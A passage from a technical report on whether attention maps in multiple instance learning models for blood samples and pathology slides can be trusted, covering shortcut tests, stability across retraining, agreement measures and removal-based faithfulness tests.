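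In the basic test, each instance is a list of 16 numbers. Ordinary instances are centred on 0, and positive bags also contain one to four positive instances, whose values either vary more widely or are centred on 1. During training, every negative bag also contains a "poison" instance with values near −10, and no positive bag does. A model can fit these bags correctly by detecting the positive instances, or it can use a shortcut, labelling every bag positive unless it contains poison. The shortcut violates the standard assumption, under which the lack of an instance can never make a bag positive.

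In the test set, Raff and Holt put the poison in the positive bags instead of the negative ones. A model that relies on the absence of poison then ranks negative bags above positive ones. A model fails the test if its bag AUC is above 0.5 on the training bags and below 0.5 on the test bags.

After training on 100,000 bags, TransMIL and the pooling layer from Ilse and colleagues both scored 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing. The older mi-Net, which takes the highest instance score in the bag, scored 1.000 in testing.

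If a network classifies a blood sample as diseased because a normal type of cell is absent, its attention map is misleading. Missing cells cannot receive weight, so the map divides all of the attention among the cells that are present, although none of them is the reason for the diagnosis. The same problem occurs in diseases where a lack of normal cells is a real sign and the model is not at fault for using it.

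The tests evaluate only bag predictions. Since the developer knows which instances are positive, they can also compute the instance AUC on the same bags with little extra work.

Passing the basic test also doesn't prove that a method follows the standard assumption, since one that deliberately ignores it passed with an AUC of 0.998. The results also depend on the rule being tested. When Raff and Holt made bags positive only if they contained two different kinds of instance, and again moved the poison, mi-Net's test AUC fell to 0.000 while the pooling layer from Ilse and colleagues scored 1.000. A developer should therefore choose a test whose rule matches how doctors diagnose the disease.

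## Testing whether attention survives retraining

A laboratory with no labelled cells can still test its attention maps by training the same model again. If the second model makes the same diagnoses but highlights different cells, the map depends partly on chance, and a doctor who sees only one of the two maps cannot tell. The test requires computing time and some patients the models have not trained on, but no specialist has to label anything.

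### The procedure

1. Set aside test bags from patients who will not appear in any training set. Fix all the settings, including the rule for when training stops.
2. Train ten models on the same patients, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training bags.
3. Train ten more models, each on a different random draw of the patients. Keep all bags from one patient together, and draw from each class separately so that a rare class never disappears.
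4. Compute every model's attention weights on the same test bags. Within each group of ten, compare all 45 pairs of models, one bag at a time.
5. Average the results over pairs and then over patients. Report positive and negative bags separately, along with each model's bag AUC.

The bag AUC matters because retraining can change the diagnoses as well as the attention maps. Mammadov, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology*, trained ABMIL from ten different seeds. Its test AUC ranged from 0.764 to 0.907 on the CAMELYON16 lymph-node slides and from 0.735 to 0.833 on BRACS. Two models highlighting different cells is unsurprising when one of them classifies badly, but worrying when they classify equally well.

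Ten runs can also miss a rare failure. If 5% of training runs produce a bad map, ten runs have about a 60% chance of producing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one bad map requires about 60 runs.

### Three measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two models put the instances of a bag in the same order. With d_k as the difference between the two ranks of instance k, and no ties, it is:

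rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ_k d_k² / (K(K² − 1))

It is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

The overlap of the top instances, or Jaccard index, is the number of instances in both models' top lists divided by the number in at least one of them. Each list should contain as many instances as the user of the attention map will inspect, for example ten cells if a doctor will look at ten.

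The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the weights themselves. If a_k and b_k are the weights from two models and m_k is their average, then:

JSD = ½ Σ_k a_k log(a_k / m_k) + ½ Σ_k b_k log(b_k / m_k)

With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 when the two models put their weight on entirely different instances.

Suppose two training runs give these weights to a bag of five cells:

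| Cell | Weight, run A | Weight, run B | Rank, run A | Rank, run B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/120 = 0.20. The top two cells are 1 and 2 in run A, and 3 and 1 in run B. Of these three cells, only cell 1 is in both lists, an overlap of 0.33. The divergence is 0.05.

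Two more pairs of runs show that the three measures can disagree sharply. In one pair, five cells have the nearly equal weights from the heatmap example (0.202 down to 0.198), and the second run reverses their order. In the other pair, the bag has 200 cells. The first run gives cell 1 a weight of 0.60 and cell 2 a weight of 0.02, and the second run swaps them. The other cells' weights are all below 0.02 and stay the same.

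| Pair of runs | Rank correlation | Overlap of top two | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cells in the table above | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Five nearly equal weights, order reversed | −1.00 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| 200 cells, top two weights swapped | 1.00 | 1 | 0.34 |

Rank correlation indicates total disagreement when two models rank nearly equal weights in reverse order, even though both models are close to plain averaging. It also barely changes when most of the attention moves from one cell to another in a large bag. The divergence is small in the first case and large in the second, so it makes sense to report all three measures.

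Each measure also needs a baseline. Two random lists of ten cells from a bag of 200 have an average overlap of only about 0.03, so a value of 0.3 is far above chance even though it may be too low for a doctor. *The Next Layer* (2025) used a correlation and a top-10% overlap to compare the attention of different pathology models. A new model's weights had an average correlation of about 0.63 with those of gated ABMIL and 0.38 with those of CLAM. The paper attributes the differences to the models' designs, but judging this requires knowing how well two runs of the same design agree.

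### New seeds and new patients

Changing the seed doesn't change the training patients, so all the models learn from the same coincidences. In the earlier example of ten patients, healthy folded cells happened to occur in four of the five diseased patients and only one of the five healthy ones. Ten models trained on these patients with different seeds could assign identical attention weights and all give the folded cells too much weight.

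Good agreement between seeds therefore shows only that the map does not depend on the randomness of training. Poor agreement is more informative, because it shows that a single map is unreliable even when the model is retrained on the same patients.

Only resampling the patients shows how much the attention map depends on which patients were in the training set. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws patients with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. In the example, one diseased patient had a rarer diseased cell shape. That patient is missing from 33% of the bootstrap training sets, so the weight of the rarer shape would probably vary a lot between models.

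The bootstrap is much worse at revealing that the folded cells' association with disease is a coincidence, because every draw comes from the ten people in whom it occurred. The association disappears or reverses in only about 3% of draws. The weight on folded cells would vary between models, but it would be too high in nearly all of them.

Splitting the patients into two halves with nobody in common is a stricter test. If a harmless trait is as strongly associated with disease in one group of ten patients as the folded cells are, the chance of an equally strong association in the same direction in a separate group of ten is about 5%. But each model trains on half the data, so the maps will be worse than those of the final model. This split is impossible for the rarest classes. Leaving out one of three thalassaemia patients at a time gives three training sets, and any two of them share a patient.

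Comparing the two groups of models helps show what to fix. If the overlap is 0.8 between seeds but 0.3 between draws of patients, the map depends heavily on which patients are in the training set, and collecting more of them should help. Part of the drop comes from smaller training sets, since a bootstrap draw contains only about two-thirds of the patients. If the overlap is 0.3 in both groups, training randomness is enough to explain the disagreement, and more patients may not fix it.

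Neither test can detect a bias that affects the whole dataset, such as the staining fault described earlier, because every draw and both halves contain it.

### How much attention changes between seeds

Researchers first measured this in text classifiers, where the instances are words. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each model with ten seeds and found that on average 40–60% of the most important words differed between runs. In one example, two models classified a review correctly and confidently but attended to completely different words. The study's training sets had at least 5,000 texts, so attention can be unstable even when data is not scarce.

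How much retrained models disagree also depends on the task. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the attention of models trained from eight seeds. Attention was surprisingly stable on short sentences from film reviews. When the task was to detect diabetes from hospital discharge notes, attention was fairly arbitrary for patients without the disease. This fits the problem with negative bags, in which no instance clearly deserves more weight than the others.

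*GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) reports an average overlap of 0.329 between the most-attended patches of tissue-slide models trained with different seeds. At that value, two lists of equal length share about half their patches. The predicted class also changed in 12.8% of cases, so some of the disagreement over patches is between models that predict different classes.

Even when overlap is low, both models may be highlighting relevant tissue, because a slide can contain more than one good piece of evidence. Li and Su searched BRACS slides for small sets of patches that were enough for a trained ABMIL model to predict the same class as before, with the probability of that class falling by at most 0.05. On 73% of the slides, they found at least two such sets of eight patches with no patch in common. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly write that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

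When two retrained models attend to different patches, retraining alone cannot show whether both attend to tumour or one attends to healthy tissue. A specialist could find out with little work by labelling just the patches where the models disagree, mixed with randomly chosen ones so that the specialist does not know which are which.

Other kinds of explanation also change with the seed. *Signal or noise?* compares the explanation maps of retrained heart-recording classifiers and reports average correlations from 0.29 for one method to 0.82 for another. Some methods give different results even when rerun on the same trained network. *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data* applied a range of methods five times each to the same models of gene activity, and most gave lists of important genes that matched poorly. A trained ABMIL model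 avoids this second problem because it always gives the same weights to the same bag.

### A hundred retrainings of the same model

The most thorough study of retraining in multiple instance learning is by Haab and colleagues, who also knew the instance labels and could therefore check whether each map was right. They built bags of 250 instances from three types of data:

- Lists of four random numbers. Irrelevant instances had a mean of 0 in every position, and the two relevant kinds had means of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1).
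- Images of handwritten digits, with threes and nines as the relevant kinds.
- Measurements of 27 proteins in single cells from breast tumours, with two clusters of basal cells (a type linked to more dangerous tumours) as the relevant kinds.

Each of the three types of data had three labelling rules, which gave nine tasks. Under the standard rule, a bag was positive if it contained the first relevant kind of instance. Under the AND rule, it had to contain both relevant kinds, and under the XOR rule, exactly one of them.

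For each task, they searched many configurations (combinations of network size, learning rate and other settings) and kept the five with the best validation accuracy, as a developer without instance labels would. They trained each of the five 100 times with different seeds, for 4,500 models in all. They called a map bad if its instance AUC was below 0.65.

| Task | Mean instance AUC | Largest gap between runs | Bad maps, one model | Bad maps, 20 models of one configuration | Bad maps, 20 models of several configurations |
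|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, standard | 0.75 | 0.74 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Random numbers, AND | 0.59 | 0.69 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Random numbers, XOR | 0.72 | 0.28 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, standard | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, AND | 0.69 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits, XOR | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells, standard | 0.76 | 0.62 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
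| Tumour cells, AND | 0.75 | 0.81 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells, XOR | 0.77 | 0.63 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

The third column compares runs of the same configuration, using only the tenth that were most accurate on the validation bags. On the standard task with random numbers, every model from the top configurations classified all the validation bags correctly. Yet within one configuration, the best run's instance AUC was 0.74 higher than the worst run's. In another, the gap was only 0.13, but a developer could not have used validation accuracy to choose between the two configurations.

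Validation accuracy was also a poor predictor of instance AUC on most of the other tasks. The rank correlation between the two across runs was between −0.03 and 0.12 on the digits and tumour cells. It was higher, at 0.50 and 0.65, on the AND and XOR tasks with random numbers, but the most accurate runs still varied widely in instance AUC.

Comparing the weights across runs would have revealed the problem without any instance labels. Two runs that rank the instances in the same order must have the same instance AUC. Two runs whose AUCs differ by 0.74 must order at least 74% of the positive-negative instance pairs differently. Matching rankings would not show that the weights are accurate, however, because all the runs could produce the same poor ranking.

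Haab and colleagues also plotted the attention weights of a few models. The good models assigned nearly constant weights to irrelevant instances and much higher weights to the clearest positive ones. The bad models assigned almost uniform weights to most of the data and high weights to a small minority of instances, which were not always positive.

These bags were easier to classify than most blood samples. About half the instances in a positive bag of the standard task were positive, so the plain average of each of the four numbers shifts by 0.5, roughly seven times the random variation in a bag's average. The network could classify the bags without useful attention, which helps explain why it had perfect accuracy but bad maps. Haab and colleagues write that their results hold for other proportions and bag sizes, except in extreme cases, such as when relevant instances are very rare. A sample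 in which 5% of the cells are diseased may be closer to that exception.

They also did not vary the number of training bags. The study shows that retraining alone can turn a good map into a bad one, but it does not show whether this happens more often with 50 bags than with 5,000.

### Averaging attention over several models

Since most runs gave reasonable maps, Haab and colleagues proposed training 20 models and averaging the weights each instance receives. The averaged weights still sum to 1. Averaging removed all the bad maps on six of the nine tasks, even when all 20 models had the same configuration (last two columns of the table). On the AND task with random numbers, the share of bad maps fell from 69.3% to 32.0% with one configuration and to 15.3% with several.

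Mixing configurations was usually better. The figures for a single configuration are means over five configurations, so they don't show that averaging failed badly for some of them. A developer who chose one of those would gain little from training it 20 times.

Averaging works when the models make different mistakes. If one model gives too much weight to one healthy cell and another to a different one, averaging shrinks each mistake to a twentieth of its size, while the diseased cells that most models highlight keep their weight. Averaging works less well when most models are bad, as on the AND task. Haab and colleagues suspect this is because the models agree poorly, and suggest majority voting, which they had not yet tried, as an alternative.

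A single run with very concentrated attention can also distort an average. Suppose that 19 good models give each of 125 positive instances a weight of 0.007 and each of 125 negative ones a weight of 0.001, while one bad model gives half of its attention to a single negative instance. The average weight of that instance is 0.026, almost four times that of any positive instance, so it ranks first in the averaged map. Averaging the ranks instead of the weights would prevent this, because no model could then move an instance by more than a twentieth of the ranking.

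Averaging over seeds cannot remove a mistake that all the models share. Suppose a folded healthy cell should have a weight of 0.002, but because of the coincidence in the ten training patients, the models give it 0.019 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds. Averaging 20 models reduces the standard deviation to 0.002 but leaves the mean at 0.019, so the map is much more stable but just as wrong. The averaged map would also pass a retraining test that changed only the seeds, because a second set of 20 models would give almost the same average.

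Training each of the 20 models on a different draw of patients helps somewhat, because a quirk of one patient then affects only the models trained on that patient. The folded cells would still get too much weight, because their association with disease remains in about 97% of draws.

### Attention that changes between epochs

A single training run can also produce different attention maps, depending on when it stops. Ye and colleagues saved the attention weights for a slide after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and computed their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the previous epoch's weights. If attention settled, the divergence would fall towards zero and stay there. They report that it kept fluctuating in four attention-based methods, including ABMIL and TransMIL, on both CAMELYON16 and BRACS. On one tumour slide, TransMIL's attention never settled into a consistent pattern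 and covered only part of the tumour.

The evidence is mainly curves for individual example slides, so it shows that attention can oscillate but not how often it does. The models were trained on about 240 slides from CAMELYON16 and 395 from BRACS. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement with different numbers of slides, so the effect of having few training slides is unknown here too.

A low divergence between attention weights in neighbouring epochs can be misleading. Ye and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with a step size that shrank along a cosine curve. If the curve ended at zero, the step size after 45 epochs was about 2% of its initial value, so the attention weights would hardly change even if training had not converged. Small changes can also add up over many epochs. Comparing attention weights five or ten epochs apart, while the step size is still large, is a better test.

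The weights can move without affecting the diagnosis because many different sets of weights give the same bag embedding. Suppose three cells have the one-number embeddings 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 give an average of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The classifier receives the same input, but the middle cell has gone from the most attended to the least. Ye and colleagues found that the embeddings allow such changes in 96% of bags from BRACS and more than 99% from two lymph-node datasets. If each embedding has 512 numbers, such changes are always possible in a bag with more than 513 patches. These percentages overstate how freely the weights can move in practice, because the attention network's parameters are shared across bags and it cannot adjust each bag separately.

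Training for longer to let attention settle can make the model's diagnoses worse. On CAMELYON16, Ye and colleagues found that ABMIL's F1 score and AUC on validation slides rose, peaked and then declined. Developers therefore usually stop at the epoch with the best validation result, but that result reflects the attention weights only through their effect on the diagnoses.

Validation AUC is also a noisy guide for choosing an epoch when the validation set is small. A tenth of the CAMELYON16 training slides is 27 slides, perhaps 11 with tumour and 16 without. Pairing each tumour slide with each normal slide gives 176 pairs, so the AUC changes by about 0.006 whenever one pair switches order, and several epochs can easily tie. Choosing between tied epochs is arbitrary, although their attention maps may differ considerably.

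A developer can check whether the stopping point affects the attention maps by saving the model at every epoch whose validation loss is close to the best, and comparing the weights on the same bags with the three measures above. If the maps agree, the stopping point matters little. If they differ, the map from the chosen epoch is one of several that the same training run could have produced, and the developer should show the doctor how much they differ or withhold the map. Averaging the weights over these epochs takes much less computation than training 20 models, but it removes fewer mistakes because all the epochs share the same patients and the same starting point. Ye and colleagues instead change the training by penalising differences between the network's attention and that of a slowly updated copy.

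Developers should fix the stopping rule before anyone looks at the maps. If a developer tries several epochs and keeps the one whose map looks most convincing, a pathologist's later agreement with that map is no longer independent evidence that it is right.

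## Testing whether attention explains the classifier's decision

An attention map can stay the same each time the model is retrained and still explain the decision incorrectly. An attention weight has no sign, so it shows how much an instance counts in the bag score but not whether the instance raises or lowers the score.

With a linear classifier, each instance contributes its weight times its class score to the bag score. Here is a bag of three instances, with the constant b = 0:

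| Instance | Weight | Class score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 | +0.2 |

The score is 0.5 and the probability 0.62, so the network classifies the bag as positive. Instance 1 has 60% of the attention but lowered the score, so a doctor who took it as the reason for the diagnosis would be wrong. Without instance 1, the other two would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the probability would rise to 0.94.

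*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) warns that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to a prediction, and attributes this to nonlinear layers. But it can also happen with a linear classifier, where a patch with an attention weight of 0.02 and a class score of 50 adds 1 to the bag score.

Multiplying a cell's attention weight by its class score gives its contribution a sign, but the sign depends on the reference point. In the four-cell bag at the start of the report, the odd-looking healthy cell contributed +0.28, measured from zero. If every cell also takes a share of b (−1.5) in proportion to its weight, this cell's contribution becomes 0.231 × (1.2 − 1.5) = −0.07. Both figures are correct, but the negative one is probably closer to what a doctor wants to know, because it reflects that the network would classify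 a sample containing only this cell as healthy. Anyone presenting a signed map should therefore state its reference point.

### Two faults that look alike

Training on few bags can make an attention map misleading in two ways. The map may not reflect how the model reached its decision, or it may accurately reflect a model that relies on a coincidence in the training data. In both cases, a doctor sees healthy cells highlighted.

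In the inverted model described earlier, the attention map does not match how the model reaches its decision. The sickle cell contributes 0.10 × 100 = 10 to the score and the normal cells contribute nothing, so the decision depends entirely on the cell with the least attention. The sickle cell also contributes 10 in the uniform and sharp models, so all three models have the same signed contributions despite their different attention maps.

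The folded cells are associated with disease only by coincidence. In the healthy person who had ten of them, they raised the predicted probability of disease from 0.007 to 0.06. The attention map correctly highlights these cells because they affected the prediction, and the error is in what the model learned.

Comparing the weights with expert labels would give both maps a bad mark without separating the causes. A removal test, which checks whether the prediction changes when the highlighted instances are taken away, does separate them:

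| Attention on diseased cells | Removal test | Likely situation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fails | The map does not match the model | Try another explanation method before judging the model |
| Low | Passes | The model relies on the wrong cells | Look for a coincidence or a bias in the training data |
| High | Fails | The decision also depends on something the map does not show | Try another explanation method |
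| High | Passes | Neither test has found a fault | Check stability on other patients |

Retraining on a separate group of patients may help explain why a model relies on the wrong cells, which passing the test does not show.

### The dispute over attention in text classifiers

Most arguments about faithfulness come from research on text, where the instances are words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

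They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. One measure they compared with attention was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each word's input while the attention stays fixed. The table gives the average τ between attention and this gradient for recurrent networks, where the representation of each word also depends on the other words, and for networks that encode each word separately.

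| Task | Recurrent encoder | Separate encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball newsgroup | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |

Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent encoders make attention weights unreliable as explanations, because the network computes each weight from a representation that mixes information from several words, while the heatmap displays that weight on a single word.

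For the second requirement, they kept a trained network fixed and searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the new and original weights was close to its maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was the same. Hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception. For these, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are strong signs of the disease.

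Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. The search had disconnected the weights from the attention network and treated each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to copy the original predictions while moving the attention away from the original weights. On all four tasks, these models classified as well as the originals with an average divergence above 0.4, but their weights could not move as far as in the text-by-text search.

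They then tested whether the alternative weights were useful to another network. They fixed each set of weights in a simpler model that processes every word separately, then trained the rest of the model. On the diabetes notes, its F1 score was 0.753 with the original attention, 0.503 with the alternative attention and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. On the anaemia notes, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931).

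A final test compared the full model using attention weights with the same model using equal weights. On the newsgroup task, the F1 score was 0.942 with attention and 0.934 with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded tasks where equal weights do about as well from the debate, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

### Which arguments carry over to bags

The objection about mixed representations mostly does not apply to ABMIL, which encodes each cell or patch separately. It does apply to TransMIL, where every patch can influence the representation of every other patch before pooling. The better agreement in the right-hand column is therefore the relevant result for ABMIL. However, Jain and Wallace used the absolute value of the gradient, so their comparison tested how strongly a word affected the prediction but not in which direction.

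The argument from alternative weights applies fully to multiple instance learning, since different weights can give the same bag embedding. The reply that one attention network must produce the weights for all bags also applies, but it is weaker when there are few bags. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained alternative models on four tasks, each with between about 5,000 and 25,000 training texts. A network that has to match the labels of only 20 patients is far less constrained, so very different attention maps should be easier to obtain.

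The comparison with equal weights also applies directly to multiple instance learning, with mean pooling as the baseline. When attention and mean pooling classify bags equally well, as they did on the head CT scans, the task does not require attention. This does not show that the weights have no effect in a particular trained model, because its output still depends on them. Whether they explain its decisions has to be tested on that model.

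### The removal test

The test needs a trained model and some bags from new patients, but no instance labels:

1. Record the model's probability for the class it predicts on the full bag.
2. Rank the instances by attention and remove those at the top, one at a time in a small bag or 1% at a time on a slide.
3. After each removal, let the softmax recompute the weights of the remaining instances, and record the new probability for the same class.
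4. Continue until the bag is empty. Then start again from the full bag and remove the lowest-ranked instances first.
5. Average the probabilities along each curve, and subtract the top-first average from the bottom-first average.
6. Repeat with random orders and with other rankings, such as signed contributions, and compare the results within each bag.

If a ranking is faithful, the probability falls quickly when the top instances are removed first and slowly when they are removed last, so the difference in step 5 is large. Random orders give a difference of about zero. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference, called the symmetric relevance gain, to compare explanation methods on tissue slides.

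For the three-instance bag above, leaving out the empty bag, the test gives:

| Ranking | Order of removal | Full bag | One removed | Two removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Top first | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Attention | Bottom first | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Signed contribution | Top first | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Signed contribution | Bottom first | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

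The difference is −0.32 for attention and +0.42 for signed contributions. Ranking instances by attention does worse here than ranking them randomly, because removing the most-attended instance makes the model more confident.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran an early version of the test on text classifiers. They removed words or sentences at the attention layer until the predicted class changed, and counted the removals. Removing the highest attention weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order, but in models that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient often took fewer still. In models that encoded each word separately, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Even in those models, ranking by the product of weight and gradient often took fewer removals than ranking by either alone. In ABMIL with a linear classifier,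 that product ranks the instances by their signed contribution to the bag score, because the gradient of the score with respect to a_k is c·h_k.

### Where the removal test can mislead

Removing one instance often doesn't change the prediction, even if the model relies on that instance. When Serrano and Smith removed the most-attended sentence from a text, and separately a random one, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84–90% of texts. Other sentences usually carried the same information. Removing one sickle cell from a blood sample with 20 would likewise leave the prediction unchanged, so the test has to remove instances cumulatively.

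Recomputing the weights can hide a contribution as well. In ABMIL with a linear classifier, removing instance k lowers the bag score by:

a_k / (1 − a_k) × (c·h_k − c·z)

Removing an instance therefore doesn't change the bag's score if the instance's class score equals the bag's weighted average, however much attention it has. In the diseased patient with ten folded cells, the folded cells contribute 1.15 of the 5.94 points that the cells add to the score. Removing all ten lowers the total only to 5.93, because most of their attention passes to the sickle cells. The contribution is the folded cells' share of the score the network computed for the full bag, while removal gives the score for a different bag.

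Removing patches may also produce a bag unlike any in the model's training data. Researchers who black out pixels in images have the same concern. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that the problem does not arise with bags, because the models accept bags of any size, but a bag's composition can still be unfamiliar. Training on random samples of patches exposes a model to small bags, but not to a slide with every normal patch missing. ABMIL with a linear classifier should handle such a bag, because its score remains a weighted average of class scores. There is less reason to trust a TransMIL model's response.

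One test is to remove the highlighted parts from both the training and test data, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy falls. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) tested the removal of pixels within blood cells with and without retraining, using datasets of 106 and 242 people. The best of its four explanation methods differed between the datasets, and on the larger one it also depended partly on the test. When there are few patients, some of the fall in accuracy after retraining may be due to the randomness of training. Retraining also tests a new model rather than the one whose map the doctor is looking at.

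### Explanations with a sign

Multiplying attention weights by class scores works only if the classifier after pooling is linear, because a nonlinear classifier's bag score doesn't split into one term per instance.

Additive models avoid the problem by design. In *Additive MIL*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues apply the classifier to each weighted embedding separately and add up the results, so each region's contribution is exact. They report that their models predict about as well as ordinary ones. However, the classifier can no longer respond to combinations of instances, which matters if a diagnosis requires two kinds of cell together.

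Other methods explain a trained model by changing the bag and observing the output. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early et al., 2022) proposes several. The simplest, Single, gives the model a bag containing one instance and uses the prediction as that instance's score. In ABMIL, a lone instance always has a weight of 1, so with a linear classifier, Single ranks instances by class score and ignores attention.

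Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the output among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, adapted it to bag classifiers under the name xMIL-LRP. At the pooling step, the method treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. If R(z_d) is the share of the output that belongs to position d of the bag vector, then instance k receives:

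R(h_kd) = (a_k h_kd / z_d) × R(z_d)

For a linear classifier, R(z_d) is c_d z_d. Substituting this and summing over the positions gives the signed contribution, a_k (c·h_k). So for the simplest ABMIL model, a laboratory can get the same result as LRP at the pooling step with one multiplication per cell. LRP is worth the extra work for deeper models such as TransMIL, where attention operates over several layers.

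Hense and colleagues used bags of handwritten digits to test whether explanations distinguish evidence for the positive class from evidence against it. A bag was positive if it contained more different digits from the supporting group (4, 6 and 8) than from the opposing group (5, 7 and 9). ABMIL classified these bags well, with an AUC of 0.97. They then measured how well each explanation ranked supporting digits at the top and opposing digits at the bottom, using the area under the precision–recall curve. Attention scored 0.45, barely above the 0.42 for random scores, while Single scored 0.89 and xMIL-LRP 0.91. The additive model, which gives exact contributions, scored 0.68 and classified the bags less accurately than ABMIL on this task, with an AUC of only 0.89.

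They also ran a top-first removal test on four sets of tissue slides. The table gives the average probability of the predicted class as patches are removed from slides that ABMIL had classified correctly. Lower values mean a more faithful ranking.

| Ranking | Tumour detection | Lung cancer type | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
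| Single | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| xMIL-LRP | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Attention did worst on HPV, a viral infection that causes some head and neck cancers, and did not differ significantly from a random order there. This was also the most imbalanced dataset, with 43 positive slides out of 433. Imbalance may have harmed the attention, but a simpler possible explanation is that most of the correctly classified slides were presumably negative. If the attention on a negative slide falls on the patches that most resemble an infection, removing them makes the negative prediction more confident, and attention gets a poor score.

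### The 2026 benchmark

*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* extends this work to ten datasets, four for classification, two for predicting a continuous quantity and four for predicting survival. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues combined each dataset with two patch encoders and three architectures (ABMIL, TransMIL and MambaMIL, which processes patches as a sequence), giving 60 settings. In each setting, they ranked six explanation methods and a random baseline by symmetric relevance gain on each test slide, then averaged the ranks.

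| Method | How it scores a patch | Average rank, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Prediction for the patch alone | 1.8 |
| LRP | Share of the output passed back to the patch | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up as the embeddings grow from zero to their actual values | 2.8 |
| Attention, gradient × input, squared gradient | Weight, or a single gradient | 4.4–5.9 |

Attention was almost always substantially less faithful than the three leading methods, and pairwise comparisons placed it in the same group as the random baseline. It came closer to the leading methods in classification, and on the lymph-node slides it did not differ significantly from integrated gradients for ABMIL or MambaMIL models. Tumour detection is easy, however, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00, so attention maps may look most trustworthy on the kind of benchmark that researchers most often use to illustrate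 them.

The architecture had the largest influence on which method came first. LRP was best for TransMIL, and Single was best for MambaMIL and ABMIL, even though Single makes little or no use of ABMIL's attention weights. The test may slightly favour Single, because when the lowest-ranked patches are removed first, the last bags contain only a few top-ranked patches and resemble the one-patch bags that Single uses for its scores. This bias cannot explain why LRP and integrated gradients also beat attention by a wide margin.

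Neither *xMIL* nor the 2026 benchmark varied the size of the training set, so they don't show whether attention becomes less faithful when bags are few. A small training set is not necessary for attention to be unfaithful, since this also happened on breast cancer datasets with more than 1,000 patients. A laboratory could test whether it contributes by training the same model on 20, 50 and 200 patients and running the removal test each time on the same new patients. If the gap between attention and signed contributions shrank as training patients were added, having few of them would be part of the cause.

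A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a setting with few patients. The researchers used breast tissue from four people, with gene activity measured at each location. They cut the slides into regions and trained TransMIL on regions from three people to predict each region's total activity for a gene. They then compared the explanation scores with the measured activity of each patch on the fourth person's slide, and repeated this for every choice of test slide. For the gene FASN, the scores from LRP, Single and integrated gradients had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four slides, which suggests that the model had learned something about where the gene was active even with three training patients. Attention had lower correlations for both genes tested, so it was a worse guide to what the model had learned.

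### What a faithful map of a bad model reveals

Serrano and Smith consider a model interpretable if its explanation of what led to an output is accurate, even when the output is wrong.

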